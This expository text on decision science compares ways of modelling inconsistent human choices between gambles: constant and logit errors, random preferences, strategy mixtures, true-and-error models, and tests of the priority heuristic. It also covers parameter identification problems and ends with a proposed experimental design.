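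The fluctuating order fitted the choices better than fluctuating values did. When students saw descriptions of the options, its predicted choice frequencies typically differed from the observed ones by 0.20, compared with 0.27 or 0.28 for fluctuating values. It did better in 14 of 16 comparisons, two for each student. Eight students is a small sample, though the many repetitions make each student's data unusually informative. The ratings may also have understated how much the students' values fluctuated at the moment of choice, which would have biased the comparison against fluctuating values.

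Changing the order in which a person considers the aspects can produce the same choice rate as noise in a comparison. If a person normally follows the priority heuristic but looks at the maximum gains first on 13 percent of occasions, they will choose B over A 87 percent of the time, the same figure as in the model with noise in each perceived difference. Telling the two explanations apart would require other pairs of gambles or a record of what the person looked at.

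### Deciding how much detail to estimate

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig consider procedural errors the most psychologically realistic kind, yet they expect a single valuation error to be the best compromise in most studies. Experiments rarely include enough problems to estimate an error for every operation. A heuristic with many such errors also starts to resemble the flexible models its supporters wanted to avoid. A single valuation error is somewhat less realistic because it must account for all the mistakes a person made earlier in the process.

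They suggest a simpler alternative for maximin, which adds one more parameter, ζ, the probability that the person mistakes a gamble's maximum for its minimum. This mistake can happen separately for each gamble. A logit rule then compares the two amounts the person takes to be the minimums.

For gambles A and B, suppose ζ is 0.10 and λ is 0.2. In 81 percent of cases, the person identifies both minimums correctly and chooses B with probability 0.73. In 9 percent, they compare A's maximum of 100 with B's minimum of 15 and almost certainly choose A. In another 9 percent, they compare A's minimum of 10 with B's maximum of 60 and almost certainly choose B. In the remaining 1 percent, they compare the two maximums and choose A. Overall, they choose B 68 percent of the time.

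A plain logit rule with λ = 0.15 also gives 68 percent, so this pair cannot show whether the extra parameter is needed. A pair with a larger gap between the minimums could show this. If B's minimum were 30, the plain rule would predict that the person chooses B about 95 percent of the time, but the rule with mix-ups would predict only about 88 percent. Raising B's minimum further would not push the 88 percent much above 90, because the person would still sometimes mistake A's maximum for its minimum. An early error of this kind therefore resembles a tremble when the gap is large.

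Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also suggest that procedural errors might fall into separate clusters, whereas an ordinary valuation error would produce a single smooth spread. This is because procedural mix-ups leave the person facing an obvious choice in some cases and a close one in others. They think such clusters could be a sign that someone is using a heuristic, but this is still a conjecture.

Using the same error for every operation also saves parameters, and they accept this as an unrealistic but sometimes reasonable approximation. They also recommend collecting response times or tracking what people look at. Such data can distinguish between models that predict the same choices, and may be more useful than adding more gambles.

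There is still little direct evidence that separate errors are worth estimating. Rieskamp compared probabilistic models with deterministic ones. The 2021 work on social circles compared constant errors with strength-dependent ones. The experiment by Heck and colleagues compared constant errors with errors that rose with the number of steps, but few of its participants used the heuristic. Nobody appears to have fitted three versions of the priority heuristic to the same people's repeated choices, one with a constant error, one with a separate error rate for each deciding step and one with noise in each perceived difference, and tested which best predicted new choices.

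Such a test could use gambles A and B. Raising A's minimum gain from 10 to 15 and then to 20 leaves step 2 as the deciding step, with the same gap of 0.15 in probability. A constant error, a separate error rate for step 2 and a logit rule at step 2 all predict that B's share will stay the same. A model with noise in every comparison, at the levels used earlier, predicts that B's share will fall from 87 to 83 and then to 71 percent. A person who weighs all the aspects would also choose A more often as its minimum gain rises, so the test would have to include a model of that kind.

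## The case that preferences vary rather than err

Someone who picks gamble B one day and gamble A the next may not have made a mistake either time. Their attitude to risk may have shifted in between, or they may have used a different rule the second time. Some people vary their answers on purpose.

### A new preference for each choice

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a random preference model in 1963, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed the idea in 1995. The model treats a person as having many preferences, like balls in an urn. For each choice, the person draws one at random, follows it without error and puts it back. The probability of choosing an option is the share of balls that favour it.

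Suppose each ball is a value of ρ, the coefficient of risk aversion in the utility function used earlier. A person with ρ = 0 prefers A and a person with ρ = 0.5 prefers B, with the preference changing at about ρ = 0.13. If a person's ρ is above that value on 70 percent of occasions, they will choose B 70 percent of the time.

The model is testable because the same urn must also account for the person's other choices. Multiplying every amount in A and B by ten leaves the switching point at 0.13, so under the model the person must still choose B 70 percent of the time. Under an ordinary logit rule with ρ between 0 and 1, the larger amounts would make the person more consistent. The random preference model also avoids the reversal that Wilcox found in the logit rule, because raising the values of ρ in the urn can only make the person choose B more often.

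### Choices of dominated gambles

The model's strongest prediction is that nobody ever chooses a plainly worse gamble. Anyone who prefers more money to less will take a 0.50 chance of winning 100 over a 0.45 chance of winning 100. Every ball in the urn represents a preference for the better gamble, so the probability of choosing the worse one is zero, compared with 27 percent under the logit rule in the earlier example.

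People choose dominated gambles much less often than logit rules predict, which counts in favour of random preferences. But they do sometimes choose them, so researchers usually add a small tremble to the model.

A tremble can explain an occasional slip, but not a worse gamble that people choose systematically. This can happen when the dominance is hard to see. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, gives an example of how it could come about:

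| | Best prize | Middle prize | Worst prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble F | 100, with probability 0.80 | 10, with probability 0.10 | 0, with probability 0.10 |
| Gamble G | 100, with probability 0.70 | 90, with probability 0.10 | 0, with probability 0.20 |

F dominates G because both give a 0.80 chance of at least 90, but F gives a better chance of winning 100 and of winning anything. A person who compares the gambles column by column might still prefer G, because its middle prize is 80 higher and the probabilities differ by only 0.10.

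Birnbaum reports that experiments have found systematic violations of dominance in choices of this type. A random preference model could allow for them if some balls in the urn were preferences that violate dominance, but it would then lose its sharpest prediction. The violations also count against the assumption, made by some theorists, that people check for dominance before they do anything else.

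Including heuristics in the urn weakens the prediction even for simple gambles. The priority heuristic can't decide between a 0.50 and a 0.45 chance of 100, because the minimum gains are equal, the probabilities differ by less than the threshold, and the maximum gains are equal. A rater using it would therefore have to guess.

### Switching between heuristics

Someone who uses heuristics could switch rules between trials, look at the aspects in a different order or apply different thresholds. The priority heuristic picks B over A, but a person who decides on probability only when the difference is at least 0.20 will go on to compare the maximum gains and pick A, because the actual difference is 0.15. If the person uses this stricter threshold on three occasions in ten, they will choose B 70 percent of the time without ever misapplying a rule.

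A mixture model gives each rule a weight, which is the probability that the person uses it on a given trial. The probability of choosing an option is the sum of the weights of the rules that select it. Such a model could fit any pattern of choices if the number of rules were unlimited, but a short list of rules excludes many patterns.

Suppose a person switches between three strategies for comparing clues, called take-the-best, weighted adding and equal weights. In the first of two problems, only take-the-best favours the option on the left. In the second, both take-the-best and weighted adding favour the left option, and equal weights favours the right. The person must then choose the left option at least as often in the second problem as in the first. Someone who chose it 80 percent of the time in the first and 40 percent in the second could not be using any mixture of the three, unless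 the difference came from chance variation in a small sample.

The example comes from *A shift in strategy or "error"?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011), which developed a way to decide between mixtures and errors for each person. Davis-Stober and Brown fitted each strategy twice, with a constant error of at most 0.03 and then of at most 0.20. They also fitted mixtures with no errors, and chose among the results using a form of minimum description length.

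They applied this to data from an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. His five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step raising the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowering the prize by 25 cents. Subjects saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart on probability. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by prize but between the two ends of the series by probability, which would produce a cycle like those the priority heuristic predicts. He had selected eight of 18 subjects because they seemed prone to such cycles, and each of the eight chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times.

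Tversky concluded that six of the eight subjects had intransitive preferences, meaning preferences that form a cycle. Davis-Stober and Brown considered three strategies: going by probability, going by prize, and Tversky's intransitive rule. If they had allowed only errors, the intransitive rule would have scored best for four subjects. But they also allowed a mixture of going by probability and going by prize, neither of which produces cycles by itself. The mixture scored best for six subjects, and the intransitive rule remained best for only two, both with the higher error limit.

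Allowing for mixtures therefore halved the number of people who seemed to have intransitive preferences. The results are much weaker evidence that the other six really switched strategies. Ranking the five gambles by probability gives the reverse of ranking them by prize. A person who chooses by probability 70 percent of the time and by prize 30 percent of the time will therefore pick the likelier prize 70 percent of the time in every pair. So will a person who always chooses by probability but errs 30 percent of the time.

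Only the 0.20 limit on error rates separates these two explanations. With a limit of 0.50, the error model would fit anyone who mostly followed one of the rules exactly as well as the mixture does. It would also score better, because it allows a narrower range of choices. Davis-Stober and Brown say that researchers should set such limits in advance and on theoretical grounds. But other researchers who classify strategies accept error rates of 0.30 or 0.40, and with those limits some of the six might have counted as people who make many errors.

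### Estimating errors from repeated problems

Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows for both varying preferences and error. In the model, people may differ in their true preferences, but each person's preferences stay the same within a session. If someone gives two different answers to the same problem in a session, at least one must be an error. Each problem has its own error rate, because some choices are harder than others, and researchers estimate this rate by presenting every problem twice.

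Someone who errs with probability e each time will reverse their answer with probability 2e(1 − e) when asked the same question twice, whichever gamble they truly prefer. The researcher can therefore estimate e for each problem from how often people reverse their answers, without knowing what anyone prefers.

Now suppose that 100 people each answer the problem twice, and p is the share who truly prefer B. If p is 0.70 and e is 0.20, the expected results are:

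| Answers | Probability | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B both times | p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² | 46 |
| B, then A | e(1 − e) | 16 |
| A, then B | e(1 − e) | 16 |
| A both times | pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)² | 22 |

A researcher can infer an error rate of 0.20 from the 32 reversals, then use that rate and the 46 people who chose B twice to infer that 70 percent truly prefer B. Only 62 percent of all the answers were B, so the raw percentage understates how many people prefer it.

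Fitting a heuristic with a constant error counts every choice the heuristic fails to predict as error. In the true-and-error model, someone who contradicts the priority heuristic twice in the same way probably has a different preference, so the error rate hardly rises.

In one of Birnbaum's experiments, 238 students answered eight problems twice each. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.11, and the model fitted the pairs of answers to every problem, but it did not fully account for the pattern of answers across problems. Half the students gave the same set of eight answers in the first round. Even if all 238 had truly held those eight preferences, the estimated error rates imply that only about 59 would have given that set both times, but 96 did. Some students were probably more careful than others, whereas the model assigns everyone the same error rate on a given problem.

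The word "error" also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Suppose instead that each person's preference varies at random between occasions, and that 70 of the 100 people in the table prefer B on 80 percent of occasions, while the other 30 prefer it on 20 percent. Nobody makes an error, but the expected results are the same as in the table. A later version of the model allows true preferences to change over time.

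### Tests of the priority heuristic

Birnbaum used repeated problems to test the priority heuristic and a family of related rules called lexicographic semiorders. These rules compare one aspect at a time and stop at the first difference that is large enough, but they can use any order and any thresholds.

The clearest test is in Birnbaum and LaCroix (2008), in *Dimension integration*. They asked 260 people to choose between a sure 50 dollars and each of four gambles with two equally likely prizes:

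| Problem | Prizes in the gamble | Chose the sure 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 or 0 | 88% |
| 2 | 60 or 30 | 72% |
| 3 | 95 or 0 | 72% |
| 4 | 95 or 30 | 27% |

The priority heuristic predicts that people will choose the sure 50 in all four problems, because the gamble's minimum payoff is always at least 20 lower. The average payoffs are close enough for the heuristic to apply, yet 73 percent of people took the gamble in problem 4.

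These results also count against every other rule in the family. Someone who considers one aspect at a time will take the gamble in problem 4 only if the higher minimum or the higher maximum is enough by itself. If the higher minimum is enough, they will also take the gamble in problem 2, and if the higher maximum is enough, they will also take it in problem 3. In problem 1, 12 percent took the gamble. Raising the minimum added 16 percentage points, and so did raising the maximum instead. So at most 44 percent should have taken the gamble in problem 4.

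This argument uses only the overall percentages, so it applies whether different people use different rules or each person switches between rules from trial to trial. Adding errors to the mixture does not explain the choices either. Birnbaum and LaCroix repeated the problems with slightly different amounts and used the reversals to estimate true preferences. By those estimates, at most 30 percent of people should have preferred the gamble in problem 4, but 83 percent did. Most people seem to have combined the two improvements.

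In another test, Birnbaum varied a feature that both options shared. One gamble paid $95 or $5 and the other $55 or $20, with the same probability of the higher prize in each. As that probability rose from 0.10 to 0.50 and then 0.90, the share of the 153 participants who chose the safer gamble fell from 71 to 49 and then 22 percent. The priority heuristic predicts the safer gamble each time. Any mixture of rules based on comparing one aspect at a time predicts no change in the percentage, because the probability is always the same for both gambles.

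Birnbaum also looked for cycles. In 2007, he and Roman Gutierrez repeated Tversky's experiment with the original prizes and with prizes 100 times as large. Of 361 participants who saw the probabilities only as pie charts, a format that should encourage cycles, 14 showed the predicted cycle in both repetitions. The true-and-error model's estimate of the share with truly intransitive preferences was 5.8 percent in that condition and lower in the others. In a newer test with different gambles, 18 of 266 people showed the predicted cycle in one set of choices and 9 in a near-identical set, but nobody showed it in both. An experiment without repetition might have counted some of these people as intransitive.

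Birnbaum's own theory, the transfer of attention exchange model, did much better than the priority heuristic. It takes a weighted average of a gamble's prizes and usually shifts some weight from better prizes to worse ones. With parameters that Birnbaum fixed before these experiments, it gives gamble A a value of 31.4 and gamble B a value of 28.9, so it predicts that people will choose A, while the priority heuristic predicts B. Among the 238 students who answered eight problems twice, 96 gave exactly the answers it predicts in both rounds, compared with four for the priority heuristic.

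That comparison is partly unfair to the priority heuristic. One of the eight problems offered a 0.99 chance of $100 against a gamble worth about $20 on average, and the heuristic is not meant for choices whose expected values are so far apart. Birnbaum acknowledges that many of his problems fall outside the heuristic's range. The choices between a sure 50 and a gamble fall within it, as do the choices with shared probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, so these are the stronger evidence.

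### The reply from the heuristic's originators

Birnbaum had criticised the priority heuristic on similar grounds by 2008, when Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig replied in *Postscript* that he had misunderstood what the heuristic was for. They argued that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each of which works for a limited range of problems. On this account, people facing two gambles first look for a solution that involves no conflict between the aspects. For example, they may notice that the gambles are similar in one respect and that one is clearly better in another. They use a rule such as the priority heuristic only if this fails. A problem on which the priority heuristic predicts badly may therefore be one that people solve with a different heuristic.

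They also repeated their objection to adjustable parameters. Models such as Birnbaum's allow a vast number of parameter combinations, and their supporters rarely say which combination applies in which situation.

The objection about parameters is weaker against the later experiments, because Birnbaum's model made its main predictions there with parameters from earlier research. The toolbox argument is harder to dismiss, since people may well use different methods for different problems. But Brandstätter and colleagues themselves say that specifying which conditions trigger which heuristic is still "the task ahead". Until someone does this, it is hard to say what result would count against the toolbox.

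A toolbox of heuristics does not explain inconsistency by itself either. If the features of a problem determine which heuristic a person uses, the same problem should trigger the same heuristic each time and produce the same answer. To explain changed answers, the choice of heuristic would have to be partly random or depend on something that varies between occasions, such as tiredness. If all the heuristics are one-aspect rules, the toolbox then becomes the kind of mixture that the choices between a sure 50 and a gamble contradict. Adding heuristics that combine aspects would avoid the contradiction, but it would mean abandoning the claim that people decide on one aspect at a time.

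### Deliberate randomisation

All the models so far assume that people try to give the answer they prefer at the time. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested this assumption in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked subjects the same questions about lotteries several times. They spaced some repetitions far apart, as in most earlier experiments. They also asked questions three times in a row, after telling subjects they would do so.

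Agranov and Ortoleva had subjects choose between lotteries and asked some questions three times in a row. 71 percent of subjects gave different answers to at least one of these questions, mainly when neither lottery was clearly better. They are unlikely to have forgotten their earlier answers or changed their attitude to risk between repetitions. Subjects could also pay a small fee to let a coin decide, and 29 percent did, which they would have had no reason to do if they were merely indifferent.

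When someone is asked to choose between A and B three times, splitting their answers can make sense if the experimenter pays out on only one of them, selected at random. Choosing B twice and A once then gives them a two-thirds chance of playing B and a one-third chance of playing A. Under expected utility theory, splitting has no benefit because the value of the combination always lies between the values of A and B, so someone who strictly prefers B should choose it all three times.

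The priority heuristic does give a reason. The combined gamble has a minimum of 10, like A, and B's minimum of 15 is not enough higher to settle the choice at step 1. Step 2 compares the probabilities of getting the minimum, and the combined gamble wins easily because its probability is only 0.23 (a third of 0.70), while B's is 0.55. The combined gamble also beats choosing A every time, and choosing A twice and B once. A person who applied the heuristic to the three answers as a whole would therefore choose B twice and A once, and would be following the rule perfectly. This is a peculiarity of the heuristic, which at step 2 takes account only of the chance of the worst outcome, and not of the chance of getting 15. There is no evidence that Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects reasoned this way.

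Deliberate splitting can produce more reversals than random error can. In the true-and-error model, the chance of a reversal, 2e(1 − e), never exceeds 50 percent. The same limit applies to a person who draws a new preference independently each time. But a person who sees a problem twice and decides to choose each gamble once will always reverse, and if a person splits three answers two to one, two of the three pairs of answers will differ. If people reverse their answers to a problem clearly more than half the time, at least some of them must be taking their earlier answers into account.

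## Whether choice data can separate error from preference

If a person picks gamble B 70 percent of the time, that percentage alone cannot show whether they make errors at a constant rate, follow a logit rule or draw a new preference each time. Observing more choices helps, but in the most common models a change in error can partly offset a change in preference, so quite different combinations of the two predict almost the same choices.

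### The scale of value

Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on λ multiplied by the difference in value. Doubling every value and halving λ leaves every probability the same, so no amount of choice data could show which version is correct. Statisticians therefore say that λ is not identified. The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for the same reason.

Researchers get round this by fixing the scale, for example by measuring the minimums that maximin compares in pounds. They can then estimate λ.

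The same problem arises when a heuristic has a separate λ for each aspect. If a person makes many mistakes when comparing probabilities, a low λ for probability would explain them, but so would a single λ for all aspects if the person placed less value on every difference in probability. We therefore cannot tell from logit choices whether the person perceives probabilities coarsely or cares less about them.

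Noise in a comparison with a threshold is easier to identify, because a researcher can separate it from the threshold by varying the difference being compared. Suppose a person stops at step 2 and chooses B 84 percent of the time when the probabilities differ by 0.15. A threshold of 0.10 with noise of 0.05 predicts this, and so does a threshold of 0.05 with noise of 0.10. If the probabilities differ by only 0.05, however, the first predicts 16 percent and the second predicts 50 percent.

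### The trade-off with risk attitude

In expected utility models, the scale of value changes with the person's attitude to risk. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, write the utility of an amount x as x^α. A person with α below 1 is risk averse and a person with α above 1 is risk seeking. (Apart from a scaling factor, this is the earlier utility function with α = 1 − ρ.)

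In one of their examples, two people consider a gamble with an even chance of paying 80 or 20. A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 values it the same as a certain payment of about 48, and a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 the same as about 52. Each then chooses between the gamble and a certain payment 2 below their own valuation. With λ = 1, the risk-averse person takes the gamble 68 percent of the time and the risk-seeking person 99 percent. The higher α spreads the utilities further apart, so the risk-seeking person's λ would have to fall to 0.15 for them to take the gamble 68 percent of the time too.

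It is therefore a mistake to read λ as a person's carefulness and compare it between people. *Psychological parameters have units* argues that the units of λ depend on α, so comparing the λ of people with different risk attitudes is meaningless, like comparing a price per metre with a price per square metre.

The trade-off also makes it hard to estimate one person's risk attitude. Olschewski and colleagues take two pairs of gambles from a set that researchers often use:

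| | First gamble | Second gamble | Chance of choosing the second: α = 0.8, λ = 0.12 | Chance of choosing the second: α = 1.2, λ = 0.0188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 18 with probability 0.37, otherwise 41 | 8 with probability 0.02, otherwise 56 | 74% | 74% |
| Pair 2 | 27 with probability 0.76, otherwise 47 | 29 with probability 0.12, otherwise 45 | 63% | 63% |

The probabilities differ slightly, so in principle the data could identify both parameters. But a person would have to answer the first question more than 10,000 times before the difference could be detected reliably. Olschewski and colleagues call this empirical underidentification. The solution is to use pairs on which risk-averse and risk-seeking people prefer different gambles.

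Even when λ is known, two different risk attitudes can produce the same choice probability. This follows from Wilcox's finding that, under a logit rule, the predicted probability of gambling eventually rises with risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of taking the gamble is 28 percent for both ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 1.5.

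Apesteguia and Ballester estimated risk aversion from the choices of 253 people. A standard model with errors in utility gave 0.66, and a random preference model gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The gap is wider for these subjects, as Apesteguia and Ballester's theory predicts, but the true values are unknown.

### Noise that looks like preference

Estimates can also be wrong when a person's preferences vary and they also make errors. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show that the two together can shift choices in one direction even if neither does so alone.

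In a simplified version of one of their cases, a person chooses between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person's α is 0.4, 0.9 or 1.4, each equally often, and they also make errors according to a logit rule with λ = 1.

| α on this occasion | Preferred option | Utility of the gamble minus utility of the certain $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Certain $5 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
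| 0.9 | Certain $5 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1.4 | Gamble | 3.04 | 0.95 |

The person prefers the certain $5 two times out of three but chooses the gamble 58 percent of the time. They would choose the gamble 33 percent of the time with varying preferences and no errors, and 43 percent of the time with errors and a constant α of 0.9. Varying preferences and errors together produce a majority for the gamble because the person errs less often when the utility difference is large. A high α makes the difference large when they prefer the gamble, so they rarely err then, but the difference is small when they prefer the certain amount, so they often choose the gamble by mistake. When Bhatia and Loomes let α take any value from 0.4 to 1.4, the person still chooses the gamble slightly more than half the time.

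They also simulated choices by people of this kind and fitted a model that allowed for errors but not for varying preferences. In the fitted model, people with an average α of 1, who on average maximise expected value, appeared risk averse. Some mildly risk-seeking people also appeared risk averse, while strongly risk-averse people appeared less risk averse than they were. Someone with an average α of 1 can therefore appear risk seeking in the raw choices between $5 and the gamble, but risk averse in a fitted model.

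Bhatia and Loomes simulated people whose weighting of probabilities was accurate on average but varied between occasions. These people usually preferred a 1 percent chance of $10 to a certain 10 cents, and a certain $9.90 to a 99 percent chance of $10. In prospect theory, people make such choices because they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The simulated people also showed the common-ratio pattern, which the priority heuristic's creators count among its successes.

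These effects are small with the settings Bhatia and Loomes used. People would choose a certain $8 over a 0.80 chance of $10 only about 52 percent of the time, and the riskier gamble in the scaled-down pair barely more than half the time. The corresponding majorities in Kahneman and Tversky's data were 80 and 65 percent. This much noise could exaggerate a real common-ratio effect but would not explain one that large. Bhatia and Loomes present their cases as proof that such distortions can occur, and say that the usual size of the distortions is hard to judge.

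### Cognitive ability and risk aversion

If noise can look like a preference, a group that makes noisier choices can seem to have different preferences. Several earlier studies found that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that this link may come from noise.

The studies used price lists, which are series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble improves from row to row, and the number of safe choices measures risk aversion. Andersson and colleagues describe two such lists in their 2013 working paper. In the first, the safer gamble always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability. The riskier one paid 5 or a larger prize, which rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the tenth. The second list had the same form, but the riskier gamble became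 attractive further down the list.

Take a person with ρ = 0.25, roughly the average that Andersson and colleagues estimated, and suppose they choose wrongly in 10 percent of rows:

| | Safe choices without errors | Average with ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| First list | 3 of 10 | 3.4 |
| Second list | 6 of 10 | 5.8 |

In the first list, the person can mistakenly choose the safer gamble in seven rows but the riskier one in only three, so errors make the person look more risk averse. In the second list, errors make the person look less risk averse. If people with lower ability make more errors, they should seem more risk averse than others in the first list and less so in the second.

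Andersson and colleagues found this pattern in an online sample of Danish adults. The correlation between the number of safe choices and the score on a 20-item reasoning test was −0.07 among the 1,756 people who completed the first list and 0.11 among the 1,142 who completed the second. Among the 905 people they could compare on both lists, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.08. A stable link between ability and risk aversion would have the same sign in both lists, so the change of sign is good evidence that the lists were partly measuring noise. But the correlations are small, and ability accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in safe choices.

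They then fitted a contextual-utility model to the two lists together. When noise was held equal for everyone, people with higher ability seemed slightly less risk averse, though the result was only marginally significant. When noise could vary with ability and other characteristics, the link between ability and risk aversion was no longer significant, but people with higher ability clearly made less noisy choices. This doesn't rule out a small link, but it shows that a study using only the first list would have mistaken some noise for preference.

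### How accurately researchers can recover λ

Olschewski and colleagues used a recovery simulation to measure how well λ can be estimated under favourable conditions, testing the recovery of parameter values instead of whole rules. Each simulated person had an α of 0.8 or 1.2, made 60 choices and picked the better gamble about 80 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the model that had produced the choices, so any inaccuracy came from the limited data.

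They chose the pairs of gambles in three ways and repeated each simulation 10,000 times:

| Pairs of gambles | Average error in α | Average overestimate of λ | Average error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | over 400% | 447% |
| No dominated gambles or very unequal expected values | 21% | over 100% | 168% |
| Only pairs on which the preferred gamble depends on α | 12% | about 40% | 76% |

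The estimates of λ are poor even with the best pairs, and they usually make people seem more consistent than they are. Some of the overestimation comes from a few extremely high estimates. With random pairs, about 35 percent of the simulations classify a risk-averse person as risk-neutral or risk-seeking, or the reverse.

Rescaling the utilities improved the estimates of λ. When Olschewski and colleagues put the expected utilities of all the gambles in the experiment on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in λ fell below 30 percent for all three kinds of pairs, but the error in α rose from 12 to 26 percent with the best pairs. Dividing each utility difference by a measure of how much the two gambles' utilities vary avoided this increase and reduced the error in λ to 24 percent. None of the four rescalings they tried improved the estimates of α for the best pairs. Scales that depend on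 the gambles in one experiment also make it harder to predict choices in a new experiment.

Sixty different problems gave estimates at least as accurate as 15 problems shown four times each, and the advantage was larger for λ than for α. Different problems provide more information about the utility function, and a better estimate of the utility function also improves the estimate of λ. This holds only when the model is correct, and repeated problems are more useful for checking whether it is.

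Estimating λ accurately takes many more choices than the 90 that each of Stott's participants made. With 180 of the best pairs, the expected error is about 5 percent for α and 40 percent for λ, or 14 percent for λ after rescaling. Getting λ to within 10 percent takes about 300 choices, and getting it to within 5 percent takes about 900.

A heuristic such as maximin avoids the trade-off with risk attitude because it has no α to estimate. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found similar trade-offs in models of risky choice, memory and categorisation, and report that a constant error reduces them. This practical advantage is not evidence that people err at a constant rate.

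### Pooling information across people

Since few experiments can collect hundreds of choices from each person, researchers often use hierarchical estimation. This method treats each person's error parameter as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the parameters and the distribution together. It pulls the estimate for a person with little data towards the group average.

Suppose the error rates in a group average 0.20 and vary between people by an amount that gives the group average as much weight as ten choices by one person. The pooled estimate of a person's error rate is then (errors + 2) / (choices + 10).

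| Person's errors | Estimate from own choices | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

This protects against extreme estimates, such as an infinite λ for someone who happened to make no errors. It also lets researchers study how noise differs between groups without treating each person's uncertain estimate as exact. Bhatia and Loomes suggest using the same structure within a person, who draws from a distribution of preferences on each occasion.

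Pooling cannot supply information that nobody's choices contain. If α and λ trade off for every participant, their estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution, which may be wrong. For example, if half the group follow maximin and the other half maximise expected value, estimates pulled towards one average could describe neither half well. And if people's errors have a different form from the one in the model, pooling will produce more stable estimates of the wrong quantity. Bhatia and Loomes say that researchers cannot yet determine the form of the noise from choice data alone.

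### What a large error estimate means

A high error rate may mean that a person was careless or perceived the options coarsely, or that the core model was wrong. Repeating problems is the best way to detect a wrong core model. If the person who contradicted the priority heuristic in 10 of 50 choices had a constant error rate of 0.20, they would change their answer to a repeated problem 32 percent of the time. If they change it only 10 percent of the time, the reversal formula of the true-and-error model gives an error rate of about 0.05, so most of the 10 contradictions probably reflected real preferences that the heuristic failed to predict.

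Repeated problems also show how well any model could do. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, had 58 people choose between described gambles and repeat half the problems at least a week later. Across problems, the share of people who took the risk in one session correlated at about 0.85 with the share in the other. Sifar and Srivastava treat this as a benchmark and regard models reported to have much higher correlations as over-precise. This limit is somewhat too strict, because chance affects the choices in both sessions. If it affects them equally and independently, a model that predicted the true shares would have a correlation of √0.85, or about 0.92, with either session.

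Researchers need to vary how much better one option is than the other to distinguish carelessness from coarse perception. Coarse perception should cause errors mainly when the options are close, while carelessness should also cause them when one option is much better. Response times can help, since someone who is not paying attention may answer quickly even when the options are close. Bhatia and Loomes favour models that build noise into deliberation, partly because these models also predict decision time and confidence.

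Process tracing, which records what people look at and in what order, can test the core model more directly. A person who follows the priority heuristic and stops at step 1 needs the minimum and maximum gains but not the probabilities. Someone who keeps going back to the probabilities in such problems is probably not using the heuristic. A single look would prove little, because people may read everything before they start to compare.

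### A design to separate the error models

An experimenter can separate constant, strength-dependent and aspect-specific errors by repeating problems while varying the deciding step and the size of the difference independently. The following problems are designed this way for the priority heuristic. The threshold for probabilities is 0.10, and the threshold for gains is 10 because the largest prize in each problem is 100.

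| Problem | Gamble the heuristic picks | Other gamble | Deciding step | Difference at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 or 25, equally likely | 100 or 10, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 thresholds |
| 2 | 70 or 40, equally likely | 100 or 10, equally likely | 1 | 3 thresholds |
| 3 | 75 with probability 0.55, otherwise 10 | 100 with probability 0.40, otherwise 10 | 2 | 1.5 thresholds |
| 4 | 61 with probability 0.70, otherwise 10 | 100 with probability 0.40, otherwise 10 | 2 | 3 thresholds |
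| 5 | 100 or 25, equally likely | 95 or 10, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 thresholds |

In problems 1 to 4, the expected values are almost equal. In problem 5, the heuristic's choice dominates the other gamble. With illustrative parameter values, the models predict that people will choose the heuristic's gamble this often:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic without errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
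| Constant error of 0.20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Logit rule at the deciding step, λ = 1 per threshold | 82% | 95% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| Fixed error of 0.08 at step 1 and 0.32 at step 2 | 92% | 92% | 68% | 68% | 92% |
| Noise in every comparison (5 for gains, 0.10 for probabilities) | 87% | over 99% | 68% | 96% | 96% |
| Switching rules: the heuristic 80% of the time, maximax 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
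| Expected utility with ρ = 0.5 and a logit rule, λ = 1.5 | 83% | 91% | 70% | 83% | 96% |

A constant error predicts the same percentage in every problem. Under the logit rule, the percentage depends only on the size of the difference, and with a fixed error for each step, it depends only on which step decides the choice. If every comparison is noisy, it depends on both. Switching between rules makes the same predictions as a constant error until problem 5, where both rules pick the dominant gamble. Problem 5 is weaker evidence about errors in the heuristic itself, because the heuristic does not apply to dominated gambles.

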